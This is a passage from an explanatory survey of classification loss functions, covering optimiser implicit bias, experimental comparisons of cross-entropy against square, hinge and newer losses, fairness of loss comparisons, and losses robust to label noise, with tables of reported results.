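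Part of the reason may be that cross-entropy ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes, so any pressure to divide it equally comes indirectly, through the penalty on large weights. Label smoothing includes that pressure in the loss by giving every wrong class the same small target probability. Guo and colleagues also calculate the curvature of each loss around its minimum in the free-feature model. The curvature is more even across directions for label smoothing, which lets gradient descent move quickly in all of them at once.

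Their lower test error seems to conflict with the equal accuracy that Zhou and colleagues found after the same number of epochs. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Zhou and colleagues used wider networks and randomly altered the training images, which usually reduces overfitting. Whatever the cause, 800 epochs are not always enough to give the losses equal accuracy.

Guo and colleagues suggest that features can also collapse too tightly around their class means, which would make the network overconfident and less accurate on new images. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 support the first part of this, but the effect on accuracy remains a conjecture. If they are right, training until the losses agree is not always desirable.

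### Other optimisers maximise other margins

The maximum-margin theorem measures the length of the weight vector as the square root of the sum of squares. This measure comes from gradient descent, not from the loss. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses only the sign of its gradient, generally maximises the smallest margin relative to the largest absolute weight. In the two-point example, it does this by keeping w₁ and w₂ equal, which puts the nearest example at a distance of 0.71 from the boundary. This changes the boundary more than switching from the exponential loss to the 1/m loss does.

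Most developers of language models use Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Soudry and colleagues observed that it does not converge to the same separator as gradient descent. Later papers reached different conclusions about which separator it converges to, partly because they treated a small constant in the denominator of its update differently. When that constant eventually dominates the denominator, Adam behaves like gradient descent. Without the constant, and with a decaying learning rate, Adam behaves like sign descent on linear classifiers.

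*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that in deeper networks, whether Adam favors a particular kind of margin depends on how fast the learning rate decays. In a three-layer network, a rate that falls faster than t^(−2/3) leads to the same kind of margin as sign descent. If the rate falls more slowly than t^(−1/6), or stays constant, Adam has no such fixed preference. For deep linear networks, the paper proves that no convex measure of weight size describes Adam's solutions on all datasets, because the limit depends on the starting weights. The theory assumes that every step uses the whole training set.

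Batch size also affects which solution training reaches. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) analyses linear classifiers trained on cross-entropy with a family of optimisers that includes sign descent and Muon, a newer method for training language models. When each step uses all the data, every optimiser in the family maximises the margin relative to its own measure of weight size. Muon's measure is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch an input. With small batches and no momentum, training may fail to classify all the examples correctly, and with batches of one example it can converge to a different kind of solution. Momentum brings the result close to the maximum margin, and larger batches bring it closer.

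Two developers who both choose cross-entropy may train towards different classifiers if they use different optimisers. A comparison of losses that uses a single optimiser tests only how each loss works with that optimiser. Penalties on large weights can also affect which classifier training finds, because they stop the weights from growing indefinitely. Soudry and colleagues note that the minimiser under a fixed penalty is generally not the maximum-margin separator.

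### Models that cannot fit their data

All these results require a model that makes no training errors. Language models seldom come close to that, because the same opening words often continue differently in different texts. The neural collapse theorem also requires fewer classes than features in the last layer, so it usually does not apply to language models, where each possible word or word fragment is a class and the classes far outnumber the features. Fine-tuning a large model for several epochs on a small set of consistently labelled examples fits the theory better.

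When identical inputs have conflicting labels, each loss again has its own best score, as with the emails that were 70% spam. A model that uses the same weights for many such inputs can't reach the best score for all of them, and the compromises it makes will depend on the loss.

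## What have experiments comparing losses found?

The theory in the last section does not settle how much the loss matters in practice. Researchers test this by training the same network with different losses and comparing the results. Before 2025, the main comparisons covered images, speech and short texts. The 2026 comparisons add newer losses and more test measures, but mostly on smaller problems.

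### Twelve losses on small images

Janocha and Czarnecki compared twelve losses in 2017, when they knew of only a few tests of alternatives to cross-entropy. They started with two artificial problems, a checkerboard and a set of spirals, each with four classes and 800 training points. In networks with five hidden layers, most losses could bring the training error to zero, but absolute error could not, whether applied to raw scores or to probabilities. Both versions of absolute error also struggled when the labels were random, so the cause was difficulty in training rather than the particular pattern. The difference disappeared in networks with one hidden layer or none.

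Janocha and Czarnecki trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With no hidden layers, the Brier loss gave the best classifier, at about 93% test accuracy. With hidden layers it was far from the best, and the squared and cubed hinge losses trained fastest. Hinge-type losses also tended to be the most accurate on new digits. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gave similar results, and they recommended the squared hinge loss to anyone who cares only about accuracy. Their hinge losses were one-vs-all, which can fail to find a perfect linear classifier even when one exists, but these losses still did well in deep networks.

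The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence also performed well, matching or beating cross-entropy on both image sets. It is defined as −log(p_y/‖p‖), where p_y is the predicted probability of the true class and ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared predicted probabilities. This equals cross-entropy plus log‖p‖, which is highest when the prediction is most confident, so the loss discourages overconfidence. It is also improper, because when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, predicting about 0.6 and 0.4 minimises the expected loss.

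These rankings are suggestive at best, because the paper used the same learning rate for every loss on MNIST and mostly gives learning curves without the spread between repeated runs.

### The square loss on text, speech and images

Earlier comparisons of squared error with cross-entropy had mixed results. Hui and Belkin report that Kline and Berardi favoured cross-entropy in 2005 after testing networks with at most five units per layer. In 2013, Golik and colleagues got better results from squared error on speech and handwriting, as long as the network started from pretrained weights.

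Hui and Belkin's own 2020 comparison was much larger. They trained ten architectures and averaged each result over five runs with different starting weights. They stopped training once validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs. The square loss sometimes needed more epochs than cross-entropy, so they also tested it with the same number of epochs that cross-entropy had used.

By their count, the square loss equalled or beat cross-entropy on 22 of 28 tasks. Their tables contain 27 results on the main test measures, of which the square loss won 17, tied 5 and lost 5. Here are some of them:

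| Task and network | Square loss | Square loss, same epochs | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching sentences (MRPC), BERT, accuracy | 83.8% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Matching sentences (MRPC), LSTM + CNN, accuracy | 73.2% | 72.5% | 69.4% |
| Film reviews (SST-2), BERT, accuracy | 94.0% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| Wikipedia text (enwik8), Transformer-XL, accuracy | 76.7% | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Speech (Librispeech), VGG + BLSTM, word errors | 9.8% | 10.3% | 10.6% |
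| Speech (Librispeech), Transformer, word errors | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, accuracy | 76.2% | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet, accuracy | 74.6% | 74.6% | 77.0% |

Counting wins exaggerates the advantage of the square loss, because only three of its 17 wins were by at least one percentage point. Two of those were on MRPC, which has just 3,700 training examples. With BERT, the gap of 1.7 points on MRPC is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 0.1 points on film reviews is smaller than its standard error, so it is not evidence that either loss is better.

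The speech results depend on the network. On Librispeech, a set of recorded audiobooks, one architecture had a word error rate of 9.8% with the square loss and 10.6% with cross-entropy. Training with both losses for the same number of epochs removed more than half of that gain. With a Transformer, cross-entropy was slightly better.

Among the image tasks, cross-entropy clearly beat the square loss only with EfficientNet. It also beat it by 0.8 points on enwik8, where the network predicts pieces of text from 204 classes. Under their own rule, Hui and Belkin should have rescaled the square loss for so many classes, but they list no rescaling in their settings for enwik8. Rescaling might have narrowed the gap.

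The results are good evidence that the square loss is competitive with cross-entropy, even with settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, but weaker evidence that it is better. In *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported similar error rates for the two losses on image data, with noticeably better calibration and robustness for the square loss. They also proved that, when the classes are separate, a very wide network with one hidden layer trained on the square loss keeps its decision boundary at least a certain distance from the data.

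### Nine objectives on ImageNet

Kornblith and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives. Some objectives were different losses, and others were cross-entropy with an extra penalty or other change near the output. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, and also froze each network's features and trained a linear classifier on them for each of eight other image collections. The table shows the linear classifier's result for Stanford Cars, which has 196 kinds of car. The fourth column is the average accuracy over all eight collections after they retrained the whole network.

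| Objective | ImageNet | Cars, frozen features | Eight collections, retrained | Class separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 60.3% | 86.2% | 0.35 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 54.8% | 86.3% | 0.42 |
| One-vs-all logistic | 77.9% | 56.1% | 86.3% | 0.43 |
| Dropout (random removal of features) | 77.5% | 54.7% | 86.4% | 0.46 |
| Scores rescaled to a fixed length | 77.8% | 45.4% | 85.2% | 0.52 |
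| Extra penalty on last-layer weights | 77.7% | 50.3% | 86.4% | 0.57 |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7% | 48.3% | 86.2% | 0.60 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 36.7% | 85.1% | 0.64 |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 15.3% | 85.6% | 0.85 |

Cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine losses, and every alternative except squared error beat it by a statistically significant margin. Most of the alternatives had a parameter to tune, such as the amount of smoothing, which gave them an advantage over plain cross-entropy. But the one-vs-all logistic loss had no parameter to tune, and it tied for first with cosine softmax, which computes scores from the angles between the features and each class's weights.

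Like Hui and Belkin, Kornblith and colleagues found that squared error came within 0.2 points of cross-entropy on ResNet-50. When they reused the same loss settings on Inception v3, squared error came last, with 77.7% against 78.6% for cross-entropy. Together with the EfficientNet result, this suggests that squared error needs fresh tuning for each architecture, although neither experiment tested that directly.

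### Why better accuracy came with worse features

Kornblith and colleagues trace the poor transfer to class separation. They measure how far apart the features of two images are by the angle between them, and define

class separation = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

In a network trained with cross-entropy, the features of two images of the same class are on average 65% as far apart as those of two images in general, compared with 16% for squared error. A network that gives every sports car almost the same features makes few mistakes about sports cars, but it has discarded the details that distinguish one model of car from another. Neural collapse, described in the previous section, is the extreme case, in which all images of a class have the same features.

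Across the nine objectives, greater class separation was associated with worse transfer (rank correlation −0.93). This correlation could have other causes, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied the separation within a single objective, cosine softmax. They did this by changing its temperature, which controls how strongly the network must separate the classes to reach a low loss.

| Temperature | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen features |
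|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.24 | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.36 | 58.5% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.63 | 38.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.77 | 25.7% |

At a temperature of 0.02, cosine softmax has the same ImageNet accuracy as cross-entropy, nearly the same class separation and similar accuracy on cars. This is strong evidence that class separation matters more than the loss formula. As the temperature rises from 0.05 to 0.08, transfer keeps getting worse while ImageNet accuracy stays level, so a developer can lose useful features without improving ImageNet accuracy.

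High class separation isn't harmful if the new task has the same classes as the old one. When Kornblith and colleagues trained classifiers to relearn the ImageNet classes from 40,000 images, the more separated features did better. On a collection of cat and dog breeds, most of which are also ImageNet classes, label smoothing beat cross-entropy by 0.9 points.

Retraining the whole network removed most of the differences between losses. This is probably because the losses had produced similar features in the first two-thirds of the network and different ones only near the output, where retraining changes the weights most. After retraining, the best losses averaged 0.2 points higher than cross-entropy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some larger differences remained, such as on a dataset of scenes, where cosine softmax reached 56.9% and cross-entropy reached 63.4%.

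### Differences between identical losses

Dräger and Dunkelau (2022) gave every loss the same tuning effort. For each loss and dataset, they sampled 30 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, trained each for 20 epochs, and used the best one for six full runs. They concluded that the Kullback–Leibler divergence beat cross-entropy on four of six datasets. As noted earlier, these are the same loss under two names, so the gaps between them show how large the experiment's own error could be.

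| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 70.1% |
| CharFontIm (printed characters) | 69.2% | 76.6% |

On CIFAR-10 the gap is 8 points, about 20 times its standard error. The six runs did not reveal the problem because they all used the one combination that the search had selected. Repeating runs averages out the effect of the starting weights, but not that of a lucky or unlucky search. Researchers who tune their losses could easily check for this by entering one loss twice under different names, as Dräger and Dunkelau did accidentally.

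*Towards Robust Training in NNGPT AutoML Pipeline* (Abramochkin, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) contains a similar duplication. It tested all 18 pairings of three losses and six optimisers on 33 image-network architectures. Two of the losses were cross-entropy and PyTorch's "negative log-likelihood", which are the same function if the network's last step takes the logarithm of the softmax probabilities. Some of the networks lacked that step, so the second loss received raw scores and became −s_y, the negative of the true class's score. A network can lower that loss without limit by raising every score at once, which teaches it nothing about the classes. The paper reports that the second loss was less reliable on such networks, but the cause is a mismatch between the networks' raw scores and the log-probabilities that PyTorch's function expects.

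### Losses that a computer search discovered

The third loss in that experiment came from genetic programming, a search that builds formulas from simple operations, keeps the ones that work best, and combines and mutates them. Akhmedova and Körber used it to find the Next Generation Loss, or NGL. For each class k it computes

exp(2.4092 − p_k − p_k t_k) − cos(cos(sin p_k))

and averages the results. Here p_k is the predicted probability and t_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Its inventors reported accuracy equal to or better than cross-entropy's in every test, including several networks on ImageNet.

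Abramochkin and colleagues did not reproduce an advantage for NGL. With the Adam and AdamW optimisers, NGL came close to cross-entropy on standard convolutional networks. NGL with stochastic gradient descent and momentum was the worst of all 18 pairings of loss and optimiser. The most reliable choice was cross-entropy with Adam or AdamW.

Small gradients may explain why NGL failed with gradient descent. If ten classes have equal scores, the gradient for the true class's score is about 0.07 under NGL and 0.9 under cross-entropy. With 100 classes, it is about 0.001 under NGL and 0.99 under cross-entropy. Gradient descent takes smaller steps when the gradient is smaller, while Adam divides each step by the gradient's recent size, which largely cancels the difference. Abramochkin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for every run and trained for only five epochs. NGL might have worked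 with a higher rate, so their experiment mainly tests the loss with default settings.

PolyLoss makes the search smaller by starting from cross-entropy, which equals an infinite sum:

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

where p is the probability of the true class. PolyLoss replaces the coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on with values that the developer tunes. According to Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, the full version is impractical and does not consistently beat cross-entropy, so its inventors proposed changing only the first coefficient. The result, called Poly-1, is −log p + ε(1 − p), a mixture of cross-entropy and mean absolute error with one number to tune.

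Poly-1 is improper unless ε is zero. With ε = 1 and two classes whose true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, predicting 0.77 for the first minimizes the expected loss, so the loss favors some overconfidence. The extra parameter also complicates comparisons with cross-entropy. If a developer tries five values of ε and keeps the best, cross-entropy should also get five tries, for instance at different learning rates.

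### A loss for small training sets

Cross-entropy maximises the probability of the label given the input. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, propose maximising the probability of the input given the label instead. Their motive is Ng and Jordan's classical finding that classifiers trained this way approach their final error rate with fewer examples, although that rate is higher.

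Bridle's speech recognisers of 1989 needed an explicit model of the sounds to do this. Zhan and colleagues avoid one by using Bayes' theorem:

p(input | label) = p(label | input) × p(input) / p(label)

The network already outputs the first factor on the right, and the second does not depend on its weights. The denominator is the average probability that the network gives this label over all inputs, which they estimate from the current training batch. Dropping constants gives the loss for example i:

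−log( p(y_i | x_i) / Σ_j p(y_i | x_j) )

where the sum runs over the batch. Suppose that only the first of four images shows a cat, and the network gives them cat probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The loss for the first image is −log(0.6/1.0) = 0.51. If the network halved all four probabilities, this loss would not change, while cross-entropy for that image would rise from 0.51 to 1.20. To lower the new loss, the network has to make the cat image stand out from the rest of the batch.

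Zhan and colleagues prove that the loss is strictly proper when the sum covers the whole data distribution and no class's probability is a fixed combination of the others'. The proof does not cover small batches. With one example per batch, the fraction is always 1 and the loss is always zero.

Researchers compared generative cross-entropy with five other losses on small subsets of three image collections, using two networks and five runs for each result. Generative cross-entropy had the highest accuracy in all twelve comparisons. The last column of the table shows the best of the other four losses.

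| Training images | Network | Generative cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Best of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | ResNet-50 | 85.2% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | ResNet-50 | 32.1% | 31.2% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | VGG-19 | 24.4% | 14.9% | 16.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 2,000 | ResNet-50 | 27.8% | 24.9% | 25.0% |

The largest gain, 9.5 points, came with a network that did poorly when trained with cross-entropy. On the same 2,000 images, switching to ResNet-50 raised accuracy with cross-entropy by 16 points and cut the gain from the new loss to 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. A developer with little data should therefore try another network before another loss. The gains on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet with 2,000 images are more convincing.

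The new loss also gave better-calibrated probabilities than cross-entropy. With 5,000 Mini-ImageNet images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 points, compared with 23 for cross-entropy. Zhan and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to any of the networks, because they considered the datasets too small to hold out images for it. Temperature scaling fits only one number, though, so a few hundred images might have been enough to close much of the gap.

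Zhan and colleagues used the same learning rate schedule for all six losses, one of which they had invented. Some of their other scores also differ surprisingly from earlier ones. Mean absolute error reached 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 training images, almost the same as cross-entropy, though it had done far worse in Mao and colleagues' experiment. Zhan and colleagues blended pairs of training images together with their labels, which may have made mean absolute error easier to optimise. The Brier loss reached 83.8% on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the usual training images, but in Dräger and Dunkelau's experiment it never rose above 10%, the level of random guessing, probably because of their settings.

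### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A classifier in use will sometimes meet inputs that belong to none of its classes, and ideally it should be less confident about them. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, tested whether the training objective affects this. They compared cross-entropy with three alternatives:

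- Triplet loss takes three images, two of them from the same class, and pulls the features of those two together while pushing the third away.
- Prototype loss learns one central point for each class and pulls the features of each image towards the right one.
- Average precision loss trains each class's score to rank images of that class above all others.

The researchers trained an 18-layer network five times with each objective. The detection score in the table is the chance that the classifier rates an unfamiliar image as less familiar than a familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. The unfamiliar images used for this score resemble the training data, which makes them the hardest to detect.

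| Objective | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 detection | ImageNet-200 accuracy | ImageNet-200 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 83.5% |
| Average precision | 94.9% | 88.8% | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Prototype | 95.1% | 87.9% | 86.1% | 80.8% |
| Triplet | 93.6% | 88.9% | 68.1% | 74.4% |

The triplet loss was best at detection with ten classes, but with 200 it came last on both measures by a wide margin, possibly because useful triplets are harder to find among so many classes. Cross-entropy was the most consistent overall. These figures do not isolate the effect of the loss, because the triplet networks scored unfamiliarity by the distance to the nearest training example, while the others used the predicted probabilities.

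Zhan and colleagues, however, found that two other losses beat cross-entropy on a related test. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to recognise photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, the detection score was 88.4% with cross-entropy, 93.8% with the Brier loss and 94.9% with generative cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues tested neither of these losses, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A developer who needs to detect unfamiliar inputs has some reason to try the Brier loss, which is simple and strictly proper.

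### What makes a comparison fair

Each loss needs its own tuning. On CIFAR-100, the best learning rate Genç and colleagues found for cross-entropy was 0.08, which is 200 times the best rate they found for the triplet loss, 0.0004. Any single rate would have handicapped at least one of the two losses. The search also has to be thorough enough that identical losses get similar results. Dräger and Dunkelau compared losses too, but their search was not thorough enough to meet this standard.

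A less obvious problem is deciding which version of the network to test. Developers usually save the network after every epoch and keep the version that does best on validation data. Apicella and colleagues measured how far the chosen version's accuracy can fall below that of the best version in the same run. Among image networks trained on cross-entropy, choosing the version with the lowest validation cross-entropy led to a shortfall of up to 18% of the best accuracy, leaving aside the worst 5% of cases. Choosing by validation accuracy led to a shortfall of up to 2%. These shortfalls are much larger than most of the differences between losses in this section.

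The rule for choosing which version of a network to keep can also favour one loss over another. Apicella and colleagues trained other networks on the C-Loss, which levels off for large errors. Choosing versions of these networks by validation cross-entropy reduced performance by up to 43%, compared with 5% when choosing by accuracy. A study that used validation cross-entropy to select every network would make the C-Loss look much worse than it is. Hui and Belkin avoided this problem by using validation accuracy to decide when to stop training.

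Repeated runs are necessary too, because many of the gaps between losses are well under one percentage point. Experiments also need several test measures. Cosine softmax has higher ImageNet accuracy than cross-entropy, for example, but its features transfer far worse. The experiment should be large enough to resemble the intended use, since the triplet loss looked competitive until the number of classes grew.

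| Study | Tuning for each loss | Runs per result | Main test measures | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janocha and Czarnecki | One learning rate on MNIST | None reported | Accuracy, speed, resistance to noise | CIFAR-10 |
| Hui and Belkin | Published settings, new learning rate for the square loss | 5 | Accuracy or error rate | ImageNet |
| Kornblith and colleagues | Loss settings and training length, shared learning rate | 8 | Accuracy, transfer, calibration | ImageNet |
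| Dräger and Dunkelau | 30 random settings each | 6 | Accuracy and two related scores | CharFontIm |
| Zhan and colleagues | Shared learning rate schedule | 5 | Accuracy, calibration, detection | CIFAR and Mini-ImageNet |
| Genç and colleagues | Learning rate and loss settings | 5 | Accuracy, detection | ImageNet-200 |
| Abramochkin and colleagues | One learning rate | None reported | Accuracy | Six small image sets |

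No study in the table meets every requirement. Kornblith and colleagues come closest, with eight runs, a realistic dataset and several measures, but they did not tune the learning rate separately for each objective. Genç and colleagues did tune it separately, but their search was modest and they used a single small network.

Filling the gap in the ImageNet experiment would not have taken very much computing time. Kornblith and colleagues trained each network in about 1.5 hours on 128 processor cores designed for machine learning. Trying five learning rates for each of the nine objectives, with three runs at each rate, would have added 135 runs, or about 200 hours on the same hardware.

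## Which loss suits wrong labels or uneven classes?

The experiments in the last section mostly used correct labels and classes of equal size, which real training sets often lack. Annotators make mistakes, labels taken automatically from the web are even less reliable, and in medical or fraud data the most important class may be the rarest. Theory has led directly to new losses for both problems.

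### How a few wrong labels can ruin a linear classifier

The simplest model of labelling mistakes is uniform noise, in which each label has the same probability ε of being wrong and all the wrong classes are equally likely to replace the right one.

With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, uniform noise does little harm. Suppose 90% of emails with a certain wording are spam, and annotators mislabel 20% of them at random. The share of these emails labelled spam is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Spam is still the more common label, so minimizing any classification-calibrated loss gives the right prediction.

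A linear classifier can fail badly when some training labels are randomly flipped. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied smooth, convex margin losses that have a negative slope at zero and fall towards zero as the margin grows. These include the logistic and exponential losses. For every such loss and every noise rate between 0 and 1/2, they constructed four examples that some linear classifier labels correctly. When the labels are noisy, the linear classifier that minimises the loss gets two of the four wrong.

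In their construction with the logistic loss and 10% noise, the correct label is +1 for every example, and the classifier has no intercept.

| Input | Copies | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.45 |
| (0.02, −0.02) | 2 | −0.14 |
| (0.02, 0.10) | 1 | 0.98 |

Without noise, a large first weight would give all four examples high scores. With 10% noise, the ideal score for each example is log 9, or about 2.2, and the first example keeps the first weight near that value. A first weight of 2.2 gives the other examples a score of only 0.04, so training uses the second weight to raise their scores. A positive second weight raises the last example's score more than it lowers the middle two, and training ends with weights of (2.45, 9.27). An intercept would fix the failure on this dataset, but the failure returns if we add a mirror image of each example with the opposite label.

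The theorem covers boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost, which were already known to do poorly on noisy data. It shows that gentler convex losses can fail too, although researchers had usually blamed the exponential loss for concentrating on badly misclassified examples. Stopping early or limiting the size of the weights does not prevent the failure. The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, which has a kink, but that loss also fails on these four examples, with weights of (1, 9.8).

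Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute the failure in Long and Servedio's theorem to the linear model. They prove that the same kind of loss gives the best possible predictions on Long and Servedio's data, whatever the noise rate, if the model is a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier, which agrees with the theory for unrestricted models. Long and Servedio's theorem is therefore a reason for caution when training linear classifiers, including on frozen features, but it is not evidence against cross-entropy in deep networks.

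Reid and Williamson prove that convex proper losses are not robust to random label noise, in the sense that the noise changes the estimated probabilities. In the spam example, a proper loss gives an estimate of 74% instead of 90%. The prediction is still "spam", and a developer who knows the noise rate, here 20%, can recover the right probability: (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9.

### Losses that add up to a constant

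Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that uniform label noise leaves the best classifier unchanged, even for a restricted model, if the loss is symmetric. A loss is symmetric if its values for the K possible labels add up to the same constant C for every prediction.

Let R be the risk with correct labels. A label is right with probability 1 − ε, and each wrong label occurs with probability ε/(K − 1). The losses for the wrong labels add up to C minus the loss for the right one, so the risk with noisy labels is

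(1 − ε)R + ε(C − R)/(K − 1) = (1 − εK/(K − 1))R + εC/(K − 1)

The last term is constant, and the factor in front of R is positive as long as ε is below (K − 1)/K, so the classifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk.

Absolute error, 1 minus the probability of the labelled class, is symmetric with C = K − 1. With ten classes, it behaves as follows:

| Wrong labels | Noisy risk | If R = 0.1 | If R = 0.3 |
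|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.778R + 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.433 |
| 40% | 0.556R + 0.4 | 0.456 | 0.567 |
| 80% | 0.111R + 0.8 | 0.811 | 0.833 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At 90% noise, all ten labels are equally likely for every input, so the labels contain no information. Below that, the better classifier always has the lower noisy risk, but the difference shrinks from 0.2 with no noise to about 0.02 at 80% noise. Detecting such a small difference takes much more data.

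The zero-one loss is also symmetric, so under uniform noise, a large validation set with some wrong labels ranks classifiers in the same order as a clean one. Developers can therefore use the noisy set to choose a loss or decide when to stop training.

Cross-entropy is not symmetric. With ten classes, its values over the ten possible labels add up to 23.0 if the predicted probabilities are equal, but to 41.5 if one class gets 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Uniform label noise therefore adds a penalty for confident predictions. With unlimited data, this has the same effect as label smoothing.

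No ordinary convex loss can be symmetric. In a symmetric loss, the value for one label is C minus the sum of the values for the others. If all of these are convex in the scores, each is also concave, so each must be linear. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, prove that, if the loss treats all classes alike and never rises with the true class's score, only one choice remains, up to constants:

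−s_y + (s₁ + … + s_K)/K

If you subtract cross-entropy's average over all K labels from it, you get the multiclass "unhinged" loss. The same subtraction makes any loss symmetric, and it turns the Brier loss into a multiple of absolute error.

Robustness to noise does not guarantee accuracy. In *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), Long and Servedio give an example in which a classifier trained with the two-class unhinged loss, 1 − m, misclassifies half of the data, even though every label is correct and a perfect linear classifier exists. The robustness guarantee means only that noise makes this result no worse. They note that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, where minimising it amounts to comparing each input with the average of each class.

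### Generalised cross-entropy

Absolute error has the guarantee but is hard to train with. The table shows how strongly an example pushes up the score of its labelled class when the network gives that class probability p. The third column is for generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, with q = 0.7.

| p | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
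| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.090 |

Once a network has learned to recognise cats, a cat labelled "truck" has a p close to zero. Absolute error gives this example almost no gradient, while cross-entropy gives it nearly the largest possible gradient. But early in training, correctly labelled examples can have an equally low p, so a loss that depends only on p can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the network hasn't learned yet.

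Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, compared absolute error with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 with correct labels. Absolute error never exceeded 38.3% test accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. They proposed generalised cross-entropy as a compromise between the two. With q = 0.7 and ten classes, this loss is nearly symmetric, because its values over all labels add up to between 11.4 and 12.9. Its gradient at p = 0.01 is four times that of absolute error.

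They then trained 34-layer networks on noisy labels. They reported each run at the epoch with the best accuracy on a noisy validation set, so every loss benefited from early stopping. The table gives accuracy on correct test labels at a noise rate of 40%. In the "class-dependent" rows, some CIFAR-10 classes have images mislabeled as a similar class, such as trucks as cars, and every CIFAR-100 class has images mislabeled as the next class on the list.

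| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Generalised | Absolute error | Corrected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 81.9% | 87.1% | 67.0% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent | 80.1% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 48.2% | 61.8% | 9.0% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent | 42.7% | 47.2% | 8.2% | 70.8% |

The gains under uniform noise are far larger than most differences between losses on clean data. When the labelling mistakes involved similar classes, generalised cross-entropy did worse than cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network may become confident in plausible wrong labels, which the loss then treats as correct.

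The last column uses cross-entropy with the exact rates at which each class is mislabeled as each other class. The method converts the predicted probabilities into probabilities of the noisy labels before computing the loss. It works very well under class-dependent noise, but developers rarely know these rates. When Zhang and Sabuncu estimated the rates from the data, accuracy in the last row fell to 34.4%, below that of plain cross-entropy.

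### A convex version

Generalised cross-entropy is not convex in the scores, because it converts them to probabilities with softmax whatever the value of q. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, replace softmax with a conversion that depends on q:

p_k = max(0, 1 + q(s_k + a))^(1/q)

where a computer search finds the number a that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is −s_y − a, which is convex and classification-calibrated, and approaches cross-entropy as q approaches zero. They derive it by looking for the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions that are consistent with the average features of the training data. If the true distribution is among these, the worst-case loss also bounds the expected absolute error, and the error rate is at most twice that.

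When all 100 classes have equal scores, the gradient with respect to the true class's score is 0.99, the same as for cross-entropy, so training can start quickly. The loss is convex but not linear, so it can't be exactly symmetric, and Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Bondugula and colleagues compared the losses under uniform noise, choosing q separately for each version by cross-validation:

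| Dataset and wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Generalised | Minimax version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 64.7% | 64.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 42.3% | 51.4% | 52.7% |

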